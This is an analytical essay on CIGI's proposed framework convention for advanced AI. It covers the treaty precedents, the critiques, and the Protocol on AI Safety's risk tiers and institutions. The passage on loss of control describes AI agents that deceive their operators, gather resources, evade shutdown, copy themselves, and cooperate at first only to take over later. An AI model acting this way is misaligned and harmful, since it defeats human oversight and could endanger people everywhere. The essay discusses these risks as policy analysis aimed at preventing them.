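# CIGI's proposed Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

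## What the paper proposes and why

The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges is an international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada. CIGI has received support from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) recommend that states agree quickly on shared aims for AI and then set the hard duties through separate agreements, starting with one on catastrophic safety risks. They call their recommendations preliminary, and the paper contains no draft treaty text.

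Duncan Cass-Beggs and Stephen Clare were the paper's lead authors, and Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara were co-authors. All four worked at CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, a programme on the international governance of large-scale AI risks. Cass-Beggs, its executive director, led strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from 2016 to 2022, according to the OECD profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. Clare later became a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the first AI safety summit, according to GovAI's *Stephen Clare*. Some of the Initiative's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long-standing interest in catastrophic AI risk, whose *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative* describes a recommended grant of $300,000.

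The paper has a 2024 copyright but no day or month. It must date from that summer, because it cites a work dated 20 June 2024 and refers to the UN summit of September 2024 as still to come.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims, principles and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which are separate agreements under the convention that states join one by one. The UN climate convention is the best-known example. A government could sign the CIGI convention (the Convention) and stay out of a protocol it disliked. The states that have joined the treaty meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties, which guides its further development. Villalobos and Maas (2024) had already made a legal case for using this form for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

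### Three global challenges

Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their proposal partly on how fast AI could improve. They describe a feedback loop in which AI assistants help with AI research, which produces better assistants. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has trained one capable assistant can run many copies at once, around the clock. In this scenario, AI could take a long time to reach roughly human-level ability but a short time to go far beyond it. They present this trajectory as hypothetical and call the possibility of globally dangerous systems within a few years "small". Their case for a treaty requires rapid improvement to be plausible enough that governments should have a response ready, even if it is unlikely.

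They then ask which AI problems a single government can't solve, and they find three.

One challenge is sharing the benefits of AI. Markets alone would leave many people without access to useful AI. In 2023, only 37 percent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. Markets would also produce too few global public goods, such as vaccines, green technologies and educational resources, because the company or country that pays for them gets only part of their value to the world. The authors suggest that states could jointly subsidize the use of advanced AI to produce these goods.

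Distributing the gains from AI is harder. Lower prices would spread some of them, but a large share could go to the few people or organizations that control the most productive systems. The paper proposes taxing and redistributing these gains across borders, through income transfers or subsidized goods. It adds that those who stand to gain are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share if they make it before the gains arrive. Its example is the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal under which AI companies would pledge to give away all profits above some very high level, such as one percent of world economic output. This seems right, but it also means that such a pledge becomes harder to secure every year, since it costs more to a company that already expects to win.

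The paper devotes most of its attention to the challenge of severe risk. It charts AI risks, including lost jobs, wrong diagnoses, privacy breaches and automated warfare, by how widely the harm would spread and how bad it would be. Among harms that could be both global and extreme, it concentrates on weaponization and loss of control.

In the paper, weaponization means the deliberate misuse of AI to cause large-scale harm. Someone might combine AI with biotechnology to engineer a new pathogen, or use it to build cyberweapons that knock out critical infrastructure across the world. The authors worry most that AI might put such capabilities within reach of many people, including terrorist groups, criminal organizations and people who are merely careless. AI will also help defenders, but nobody knows whether defence will keep pace, and some defences, such as mass surveillance, could create global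 risks of their own.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. The argument for taking it seriously goes step by step:

- Developers are building agents, meaning systems that make plans and pursue goals with little oversight. The more useful these become, the harder they may be to understand.
- Switching them off could become difficult, either because institutions such as financial markets have come to depend on them or because they copy themselves faster than operators can react.
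- If a developer has specified an agent's goals badly, or has put too few limits on its actions, it may deceive its operators, gather resources and evade shutdown. An appendix gives the reason: almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and without an off switch, so a very capable system might cooperate at first and take over once it could.
- In the extreme case, such a system locks people out of digital infrastructure or military command, or eliminates them.

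The authors grant that this may sound unrealistic, but reply that no known technique reliably aligns an AI system's behaviour with complex human values, or even with common sense. If so, nobody can rule the danger out, which is a good reason to watch AI development closely and prepare the means to stop it. But this doesn't establish how likely the danger is, which a government would want to know when deciding how much economic growth to give up for safety. The authors leave that judgment to a later political process, in which restrictions would rise with a system's assessed risk.

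A footnote mentions other routes to catastrophe. Handing many decisions to AI could make society fragile enough to collapse suddenly. People could lose control gradually, without a takeover, because AI does their jobs faster and more cheaply. Or whoever controls powerful AI (or the AI itself) could shape human beliefs so thoroughly that values stop changing, which is known as values lock-in. "Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges" sets these aside on the grounds that weaponization and loss of control are "particularly clear and important". That is a reasonable way to keep a paper short, but it excludes the slower dangers before the design work begins.

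The remaining challenge is who makes the decisions. The paper argues that a small and unrepresentative group of people in rich countries, many of them at a handful of AI companies, now makes choices that could impose severe risks on everyone else. These include whether, and under what conditions, to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities. Other questions will follow, such as when to hand oversight of critical systems to AI, how to handle shifts in the balance of power between countries, and what rights AI systems would have if they gained moral or legal standing. The paper calls for inclusive deliberation to start before any of these becomes urgent. Its objection is to the legitimacy of the current arrangement, so it would apply even if the companies' choices all turned out well.

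### Why the efforts of 2024 looked insufficient

By mid-2024, governments were already working together on AI. The UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March, an advisory body was preparing recommendations for the Secretary-General, and UN members were negotiating a Global Digital Compact. The G7 group of rich democracies had a code of conduct for AI developers. At the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the follow-up summit in Seoul, governments promised to work on common risk thresholds and to connect national AI safety institutes.

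Cass-Beggs and colleagues welcome these efforts but consider them inadequate. None would distribute benefits on the scale that advanced AI might make possible. None has created consistent safety standards, with the monitoring and enforcement needed to make them hold everywhere, or a legitimate process for deciding when to build systems far more capable than people. Compliance with the G7 code, for example, is voluntary.

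The complaint applies less well to a binding treaty that the Council of Europe had just adopted. Its name is confusingly similar to that of CIGI's proposal, because it is also called a framework convention on AI, though its full title adds human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and has 16 signatories, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Any country can join it, and it may cover the most advanced models. But each member can decide how it applies to private companies, which were building the systems that CIGI's paper addresses.

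The CIGI paper holds existing efforts to a demanding standard: whether they could cope if AI transformed the world quickly. Almost no institution had that job in 2024. Someone who expects slow AI progress could accept every fact in the paper's survey and still see no need for a new treaty.

### The Convention and its nine potential protocols

The Convention would commit its members to one broad objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive artificial intelligence on behalf of all humanity". Each adjective corresponds to one of the three challenges.

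The Convention's principles would start from values such as cooperation, equity, proportionality and preparedness. Some of the suggested principles are more specific. States would accept that the extent of their cooperation should match the scale of the problem. They would commit to addressing the whole range of AI challenges while giving priority to urgent ones, such as critical risks to public safety. They would prepare for worst cases and stay ready to adapt if things went better. Another principle requires joint action to be strong enough to be "fully effective" while infringing as little as possible on state sovereignty. Those two demands will conflict when, for example, inspectors want to enter a data centre. The Convention would leave the protocols to resolve that conflict, as framework conventions are generally meant to do.

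The Convention would need few institutions of its own. It would set up the Conference of the Parties and the usual procedures for reviewing progress, promoting compliance and settling disputes. The paper recommends leaving other bodies to the protocols, so that arguments over institutions don't delay the first signature.

They sketch nine potential protocols, with letters from A to I:

| Challenge | Potential protocols |
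|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | **A.** Widespread and equitable access to safe AI tools, capacity and skills |
| | **B.** Use of AI to produce global public goods |
| | **C.** Equitable benefit sharing, such as global distribution of productivity gains |
| Mitigating risks | **D.** Risks to global public safety, such as weaponization and loss of control |
| | **E.** Concentrations of power in the control of AI |
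| | **F.** AI "super-persuasion" and the protection of freedom of thought |
| | **G.** Global risks from military use of AI |
| Making decisions | **H.** Legitimate and effective decisions on future AI developments that affect all humanity |
| | **I.** Inclusive global reflection on the possible emergence of human-level general AI and of sentient AI |

The list of protocols is illustrative. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that existing agreements may already cover part of it and that some subjects may suit a separate treaty better. Only D, under the name Protocol on AI Safety, has a design, which includes risk tiers and proposed institutions. The other eight protocols are entries in a diagram. Going by the table of contents, the design takes up about five of the paper's 34 pages, and an appendix adds more on the institutions.

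### Concentration of power

The brevity does little harm to most of those eight protocols, because the discussion of the three challenges at least explains what each would be for. But the entire text of Protocol E is "Prevent concentrations of power in the control of AI," and the paper has no section on why such concentration would be dangerous, how it might come about or what states could promise one another to prevent it.

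Elsewhere, Cass-Beggs and colleagues do object to company insiders making decisions for the world, and they expect much of the surplus from AI to go to only a few owners. In the appendix, they warn that companies or individuals who control powerful AI could gain undue influence over politics, for example by capturing their regulators. They also include an entry on AI-enabled totalitarianism, which in the worst case might make an oppressive regime impossible to dislodge.

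None of these remarks leads to a remedy aimed at power itself. Redistribution is meant to address unequal gains, but a company that paid its full share under a Windfall Clause would still control its systems. A more inclusive process is meant to address unrepresentative decisions, but it could still put great power in one place. The Protocol on AI Safety would do something similar, since the most capable systems it permits would exist only in a single international laboratory.

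The safety protocol wouldn't obviously cover the problem in another way either. A government, or a small group inside a company, could use a perfectly obedient AI system to make its own position permanent. That would not be a loss of control in the paper's sense, and it need not involve releasing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. The paper doesn't stretch "misuse" to cover this case, though one could, and a government in that position would surely contest that reading.

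*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* gives three reasons for putting safety first: the harm could be enormous, it could come soon, and all societies share an interest in avoiding it. The first two apply about as well to concentration of power, at least if the appendix is right about regimes that nobody can dislodge. The third applies less well, because a runaway AI system threatens every government, while a concentration of power benefits whoever holds it, and the states best placed to hold it are the ones whose signatures a treaty would need most. The paper doesn't make this argument. It says only that agreement on other challenges may take more time, and that giving safety priority doesn't rank it above everything else. But the argument is probably the best defence of putting safety first, and it suggests that protocol E would be among the hardest of the nine to negotiate.

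The paper names concentration of power as a problem and reserves protocol E for it, but the protocol still has to be drafted, beginning with what would count as a concentration and whether the duties would fall on states, companies or both. Other CIGI publications address the subject more directly. Lippoldt's *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge* (2024) is entirely about concentration in AI innovation. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* calls for new institutions that would spread power and expertise beyond technology companies and venture capitalists. It suggests a publicly owned supply of computing power and a rule that AI companies reserve part of their own capacity for independent researchers. This is modest compared with the danger described in the CIGI appendix, but protocol E contains no duty as specific.

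## The staged pathway and the earlier treaties behind it

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to start with the easy part, signing the Convention. Almost everything that could burden a government, such as licences, inspections or a ban on certain systems, would come later, in the protocols.

The Protocol on AI Safety would be an early priority. A core group of states, which the paper doesn't name, could adopt it first, but it should eventually apply to all states, because a single country outside it could build a system that endangers everyone else. Other protocols could go ahead at the same time or later, depending on how urgent and contentious they are. The stages may overlap, since the executive summary recommends adopting the Convention and its "initial Protocol(s)" as soon as possible and improving them over time. The paper sets no dates or rule for how many states, or which ones,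 must ratify before either treaty enters into force.

"Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges" gives three reasons for putting safety first. The severity of the harm, possibly including billions of deaths, and the short timelines are reasons for states to hurry. Only the third, their shared interest in avoiding catastrophe, is a reason to think they can hurry, since according to the paper it may make agreement on safety "somewhat easier".

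*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* notes that governments can negotiate on several subjects at once, so an early safety protocol need not delay talks on the other subjects. This may not reassure a poorer country that cares mostly about access to AI, because the leading AI powers have less reason to make concessions on sharing benefits once they have the protocol they want most.

In a footnote, the paper names two existing framework conventions, the UN treaties on climate change and on transnational organized crime. It does not discuss their outcomes, which were very different.

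### Climate change

States adopted the climate convention on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994, according to UNFCCC's *Status of Ratification of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). It worked very well at getting nearly every state to sign, with 166 signatures by June 1993.

Binding limits on emissions took much longer. The parties agreed to negotiate a protocol only in 1995, at their first conference, according to a timeline by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, five years and seven months after the convention. It entered into force on 16 February 2005, 12 years and nine months after the convention, and its binding targets covered only developed countries.

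More than half of that time passed after the negotiators had finished, because of Kyoto's ratification rule. According to the United Nations treaty record, at least 55 parties had to ratify, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for more than a third of those emissions, signed in 1998 but never ratified, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

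A protocol on AI safety would need a rule about which countries must join before it takes effect. Requiring the countries with most of the world's advanced computing power to join would let the United States or China block it. Without that requirement, the protocol might take effect without them and not cover the systems it was written for. The proposal for a core group doesn't settle this, because the outcome depends on which countries are in the group.

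The climate regime's later history is mixed. In December 2012, the parties adopted a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period, according to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took less than 11 months to enter into force, and 194 of the convention's 198 parties have joined it, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. But Paris lets each country choose its own target, which helps explain the speed.

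Membership can also shrink. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and on 27 February it gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention itself (United Nations, 2026). Any party that has been a member for three years can leave the convention on one year's notice, so the US withdrawal takes effect in February 2027. No other country has announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. If the CIGI Convention had a similar clause, it could lose a leading AI power just as quickly.

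### Transnational organized crime

The other treaty in the footnote, the convention against transnational organized crime, was adopted at almost the same time as its detailed protocols. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 15 November 2000, together with protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling, and added a protocol on firearms the following May. The convention entered into force on 29 September 2003 and the trafficking protocol on 25 December, according to the UN's official history of the treaty. The smuggling protocol followed in January 2004 and the firearms protocol in July 2005.

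The process was even faster than those dates suggest, because the convention itself imposes hard duties. Its 41 articles require states to criminalize taking part in an organized criminal group, money laundering and corruption, and to provide for seizing the proceeds. States accepted these duties when they joined the convention, without waiting for a protocol. The convention is therefore a framework convention only in a loose sense, and a doubtful precedent for a treaty that would put off the difficult parts.

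One committee drafted the whole package over 249 meetings. The General Assembly had given it a deadline of 2000, and several governments had already written texts before it began: the United States and Argentina on trafficking, Canada on firearms, and Austria and Italy on migrant smuggling. Ministers had met in Naples to discuss organized crime in 1994, six years before adoption, and Poland had submitted a draft framework convention in 1996.

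The treaty's subject surely helped as well, because governments generally want to suppress criminal gangs and the treaty gives them more power to do it. A treaty on advanced AI would require a few governments to restrain some of their most valuable companies.

### The ozone layer

The ozone treaties are the usual example of a framework convention that worked quickly, though the CIGI paper doesn't mention them.

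The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took up the idea of an ozone convention in 1981, but doubts about the science and the available technology made the early negotiations very difficult, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*. Delegates adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985 (UNEP, *Vienna Convention Final Act*, 1985). It provided for research, monitoring and exchange of information, but had no binding controls or targets (Government of Türkiye, *Vienna Convention*).

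Work on a protocol started without delay. States adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987, just under two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988. The protocol followed on 1 January 1989, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's treaty record. States have since amended the protocol five times, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* reports that in 2009 the two agreements became the first treaties in UN history to reach universal participation, with 196 parties.

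Ozone depletion was easier to address than climate change for several reasons. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A small number of chemical companies made most of the harmful substances and had good prospects of finding substitutes. The protocol's design also helped. It could take effect once 11 parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed out. A core group could therefore start without everyone, and the others had a reason to follow. This is about as close as any earlier treaty comes to the path Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

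### How long binding detail took

The table counts from the adoption of each convention to the adoption and entry into force of its first protocol.

| Subject | Convention adopted | First protocol adopted | First protocol in force | Years to adoption | Years to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime | November 2000 | November 2000 | December 2003 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
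| Climate change | May 1992 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 5.6 | 12.8 |

If states had adopted the CIGI Convention when the paper came out in mid-2024, a safety protocol would enter into force in 2028 at the pace of the ozone treaties, or in 2037 at the pace of the climate treaties. Both dates are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to negotiate the Convention itself. Negotiating the ozone convention took about four years. Even the ozone pace is slow if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, as the paper suggests.

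Three cases are too few to show how much of the difference in speed comes from the form of the treaty. But all three used a framework with protocols, and the time they took to become binding still varied by a factor of four, so the subject probably matters more than the form. This is a problem for the argument from shared interest, because every society also has an interest in a stable climate, yet the cost of cutting emissions and the dispute over who should pay slowed Kyoto down.

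A handful of companies make advanced AI, as was the case with ozone-depleting chemicals. But like fossil fuels, advanced AI is worth a great deal of money and has no substitute that would let a country give it up easily. It also has far more military value than refrigerants or coal. On balance, the climate record looks like the better guide, unless some event prompts action on AI as the Antarctic hole did on ozone.

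Such an event is also the best argument for having a framework in advance. When the news from Antarctica came, governments already had a convention and a forum in which to negotiate. Cass-Beggs and colleagues make a related point about AI, arguing that governments that prepare early are less likely to adopt ill-considered measures in a sudden crisis. If the Convention's purpose is to prepare governments in this way, it could be worth having even if it achieved little in its first years. But it would have to exist before the crisis, and the crisis would have to leave time to negotiate.

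### The Council of Europe's convention

A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, adopted it in 2024 as a human rights treaty. Countries that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, they can either apply the convention's duties or address the risks through other measures.

Villalobos and Maas consider it a significant achievement with large gaps. They think it pays less attention to the risks from the most advanced models, and that most of its duties repeat rules already in international law. Besides the leeway over private companies, it makes exceptions for national security, defence and activities before a system is deployed. The last exception matters a great deal for the dangers in the CIGI paper, because a developer could lose control of a system, or thieves could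 steal it, before release.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is open to countries around the world, but states outside the original group can join only if the existing parties agree unanimously, and some may not want to join. Villalobos and Maas recall the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention, which Brazil didn't join until 2022 and India still hadn't joined when they wrote, partly because neither country had helped negotiate it. The AI convention has 16 signatories, far fewer than the 166 that the UN climate convention gained in about a year, though a regional organization was never likely to match the UN. Signing also doesn't make a state a party; the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

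The CIGI Convention would differ in being negotiated globally from the start and in covering catastrophic risks. The Convention itself places no duties on companies, so whether it would bind them any more tightly depends on the safety protocol.

### The danger of an empty shell

Villalobos and Maas examine the general case for a framework convention on AI. They are sympathetic to the CIGI proposal and intend their chapter to complement it, and they thank Cass-Beggs and Clare for comments. But they worry more than the CIGI authors do about what can go wrong.

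CIGI's paper compares the two-step process of a convention followed by protocols with what it calls the piecemeal approach, where states write separate, detailed treaties on single issues, with no mechanism for adding to them later.

One argument for the two-step process is political. Villalobos and Maas think that without a common treaty, AI governance could split in two. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with rules mild enough to protect their lead. A group of countries in the Global South, perhaps led by China, might respond with a treaty that stresses benefit sharing and strict limits on risk. A broad convention could include something for both groups. It would also guarantee each member a seat in later negotiations, so that powerful states couldn't choose new partners for every issue.

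Uncertainty about AI is another argument for starting with a framework. A technology is easiest to regulate early, before its effects are known, and hardest once they are clear and people depend on it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. States that write a detailed AI treaty now may get the details wrong and be stuck with them for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. A framework lets them wait for better evidence before they commit to specifics.

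But waiting is also the approach's main weakness. Villalobos and Maas doubt that it is safe to begin with vague duties when the risks from AI may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair. They find that the biodiversity process was slow too, with its two main protocols entering into force 10 and 21 years after the convention itself. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate. Whatever kept states from agreeing on firm duties in the convention will still be there when they negotiate the protocol.

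Vague duties can do harm in the meantime. Ambitious governments can treat them as a minimum and go further, but others will do only the minimum. Some will ratify the convention and refuse the protocols. At worst, states end up with an empty institution that holds meetings and gives the impression that AI is regulated internationally while better solutions go unused. That seems worse than openly failing to agree, which would at least leave the problem visible.

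Villalobos and Maas still conclude that some agreement is arguably better than none, and that a framework convention may be the only tractable option, though other scholars think no new AI treaty is feasible. They propose a hybrid convention with a wide scope, which would leave contested subjects to protocols but contain firm duties from the start wherever states already agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, setting detailed rules on moving waste across borders and leaving the disputed question of liability to a later protocol.

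For AI, they suggest putting several things in the convention itself:

- **Red lines.** States would prohibit certain systems, such as very advanced ones that might be misaligned or that anyone could easily misuse.
- **Verification.** An international institution would check compliance immediately. If that proved politically impossible, the treaty would set up a basic system that the Conference of the Parties could strengthen without a new protocol.
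- **A negotiating agenda.** The treaty would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps within fixed periods.
- **Economic incentives.** Access to other members' markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, would depend on compliance.

The weak point is the claim that states already agree on enough to fill such a treaty. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to a growing view that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. Hardly any government would vote against trustworthy AI, and voting for it requires no sacrifice, whereas banning a class of advanced systems requires a large one. One of their suggested red lines concerns systems capable of "longer-range planning", which developers now advertise. If states discovered during negotiations that they didn't agree after all, the hybrid would revert to an ordinary framework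 convention, or there would be no convention.

### How close the CIGI design comes

The CIGI proposal has the wide scope of the hybrid, but the Convention itself lacks the firm duties. Prohibitions, common standards and verification would be in the Protocol on AI Safety, so a state could join the Convention, refuse the protocol and have very few obligations. In this respect, the design is closer to the climate convention than to the organized crime convention.

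The CIGI proposal partly meets the request for an agenda, since it lists subjects for protocols and picks one to begin with. But the list is illustrative, and no state would have a duty to negotiate anything on it by any date. The proposal is even weaker on incentives. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that someone has yet to work out how to get states to join institutions that would limit their own use of AI. Their protocols on access and benefit sharing could provide an answer, because they would create things that countries want. The nuclear non-proliferation regime uses a similar bargain, offering help with civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. But the CIGI paper keeps benefits and safety in separate protocols that states could join individually, and it never makes one a condition of the other.

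Most of this could be repaired without abandoning the design. States could negotiate the Convention and the safety protocol together, against a deadline, and open both for signature on the same day, as they did with the organized crime convention and its trafficking protocol. This would be compatible with the wish to adopt the Convention and its first protocol quickly, and the result would in effect be a hybrid. But it would lose some of the speed that made a framework attractive, because states would again have to settle the hard arguments before signing anything. A smaller change would be to keep the two steps and write into the Convention a date by which negotiators must finish the safety protocol. A deadline can't force states to agree, but it would make it harder for them to treat signing the Convention as the end of their work.

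## The Protocol on AI Safety

The Protocol on AI Safety would contain the firm duties that the Convention lacks. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest three, and caution that states and researchers still have to work out which ones to adopt:

- No state would allow anyone within its "sphere of effective control" to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorized it.
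- Every state would follow and enforce common standards. These could cover the companies that supply computing power as well as those that develop models, along with liability and the accreditation of independent safety testers.
- Every state would cooperate fully with verification, for example by accepting monitoring of its AI facilities.

Unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, the protocol would make each state responsible for every company under its control, from the start of development. It would make an exception for authorized systems, but it isn't clear why anyone would authorize a risk they consider unacceptable.

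### The four risk tiers

The restrictions on a system would depend on its risk, meaning the likelihood of harm times its severity. The paper sketches four tiers, for planned systems as well as existing ones:

| Tier | Assessed global risk | Who could develop and use the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, as far as the protocol is concerned; governments could still regulate, and common liability rules might apply |
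| Two | Manageable | Licence holders, under common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only the international joint lab |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safety methods reduce the risk to a tolerable level |

A tier-two licence could require tests by independent evaluators and enough cybersecurity to stop determined hackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Users would need licences too, but the paper doesn't say whether ordinary customers count as users. If they do, the requirement would be unworkable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of customers.

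Tier three is meant to address competition, which may lead companies or countries to cut corners on safety. A single lab would have no rivals, at least among the protocol's members. An open question is whether assessors should judge a system's risk as if a company held it or as if it were inside the lab. The answer could easily change the system's tier, because a system that would be disastrous on the open market might be safe enough in a guarded lab.

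### How a decision would pass between the institutions

The protocol would need a council, a commission, an agency, a laboratory and an adjudicator, though existing bodies could take on some of these roles.

Suppose a company wants to train a new model. The council, a political body, would already have set the boundaries between the tiers. The commission, a scientific body, would assess the risk of models of that type and advise the council and the agency. If the model fell into tier two, the company would apply for a licence, normally to a national organization that the agency had accredited. In countries without one, the agency could issue licences itself.

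If the model fell into tier three, the company couldn't build it, but the joint lab could, provided the agency recommended it, the council authorized it and the potential global benefits justified it.

The agency would also monitor compliance. If it found that a state had let a company train an unlicensed model, it would recommend a response, and the council would decide on enforcement, which could include sanctions. A dispute between states would go to the adjudicator, which would send its findings and any proposed penalties back to the council.

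Nearly every process in the protocol ends with a decision by the council, so its voting rule matters a great deal, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't propose one. If the large powers had vetoes, the United States and China could each block sanctions against themselves. Equal votes for every state would let countries with no leading developers decide what American and Chinese companies may build. The protocol's principles call for a "legitimate and globally representative process", which sounds closer to equal votes, but the countries whose membership matters most would be the least likely to accept them.

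### How much risk, and how risky

The design separates a political question from a scientific one. The council would decide how much risk the world should tolerate, and the commission would estimate how much risk a given system poses.

For the political question, the paper suggests looking at other industries where safety is critical. Regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. This shows that societies can set a numerical limit on a risk, but the same limit would be far too lenient for AI. A reactor accident does mostly regional damage, while the paper considers AI disasters that could kill billions of people. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of killing a billion people means 100,000 expected deaths a year from a single AI system.

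The scientific question is harder because the methods for answering it are still at an early stage. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the commission to produce a reasonable range of risk estimates and the regulators to rely on the highest ones.

In an example with invented numbers, the council measures risk as the annual chance of a global catastrophe. It caps tier one at one in 100 million, tier two at one in a million and tier three at one in 10,000. A company proposes a model, and the commission's estimates run from one in 20 million to one in 2,000. Most of its scientists favour one in five million, which would mean tier two. But the most conservative estimate is one in 2,000, so the model goes into tier four and nobody may train it.

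The pessimists mainly worried that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. In trials, smaller models of the same kind show no such effect, and the highest estimate falls to one in 50,000. This puts the model in tier three, so the joint lab may train it. The lab then runs the model for a year, and every attempt to shut it down succeeds. After that, the highest estimate falls to one in three million, and companies can apply for licences. The estimate that most scientists favoured stayed the same throughout; the model changed tiers because the uncertainty shrank. The rule is designed this way to give developers a reason to pay for better risk research.

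The rule also depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Whoever decides which estimates to exclude as unreasonable decides the tier, so the political argument could move into the commission. New evidence could also show that a licensed model is more dangerous than scientists had thought. Its developer could then switch off its own copies, but not copies that strangers had downloaded.

### Risk tiers or training compute

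Most rival proposals set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI, among others. The table compares their thresholds with the CIGI tiers; a dash means the review lists no such threshold.

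| Proposal | Regulated above | Only in an international lab above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (two papers) | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Negligible risk | Manageable risk | Tolerable risk |

The highest starting threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, so these proposals disagree about where the danger begins. But a compute threshold is more practical than a standard like "tolerable risk", which inspectors can't check for in a building. Developers can calculate their training compute before they start, and inspectors can look for the large numbers of chips that training requires, which come from a concentrated supply chain.

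A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because developers need less computing power to reach the same capability as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The CIGI tiers could stay as they are while the commission changed its methods. The commission could still use compute as a proxy for risk where it lacked better evidence.

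In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that show how badly training compute can perform as a stand-in for capability. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A threshold of 10²⁶, which a US executive order used in 2023, would therefore have missed them. Days before Anthropic published its figures, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated the leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. Both could be right, since a few Claude models may have been much larger than the rest, but a regulator who relied on the higher figure would have set the threshold in the wrong place.

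Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text. Developers then put the raw model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and can add a lot of capability while barely changing the loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

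These scores came from different test set-ups, and Anthropic has a stake in which measure regulators choose. Still, the gap between 127 and 149 is large. A compute threshold that counted only the first stage of training would have the same flaw, and researchers disagree about whether thresholds should count the later stages.

Kaplan would replace a single limit with several measures: the capability of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The CIGI commission would take a similar approach. Compute seems useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a poor basis for assigning them to tiers.

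### Slow progress and fast progress

Cass-Beggs and colleagues test their protocol against two opposite scenarios. In one, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers make breakthroughs in controlling it. Governments then manage most systems domestically. International rules cover basics such as protecting the most powerful models from hackers and forbidding the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The joint lab has little to do, and tier four is empty.

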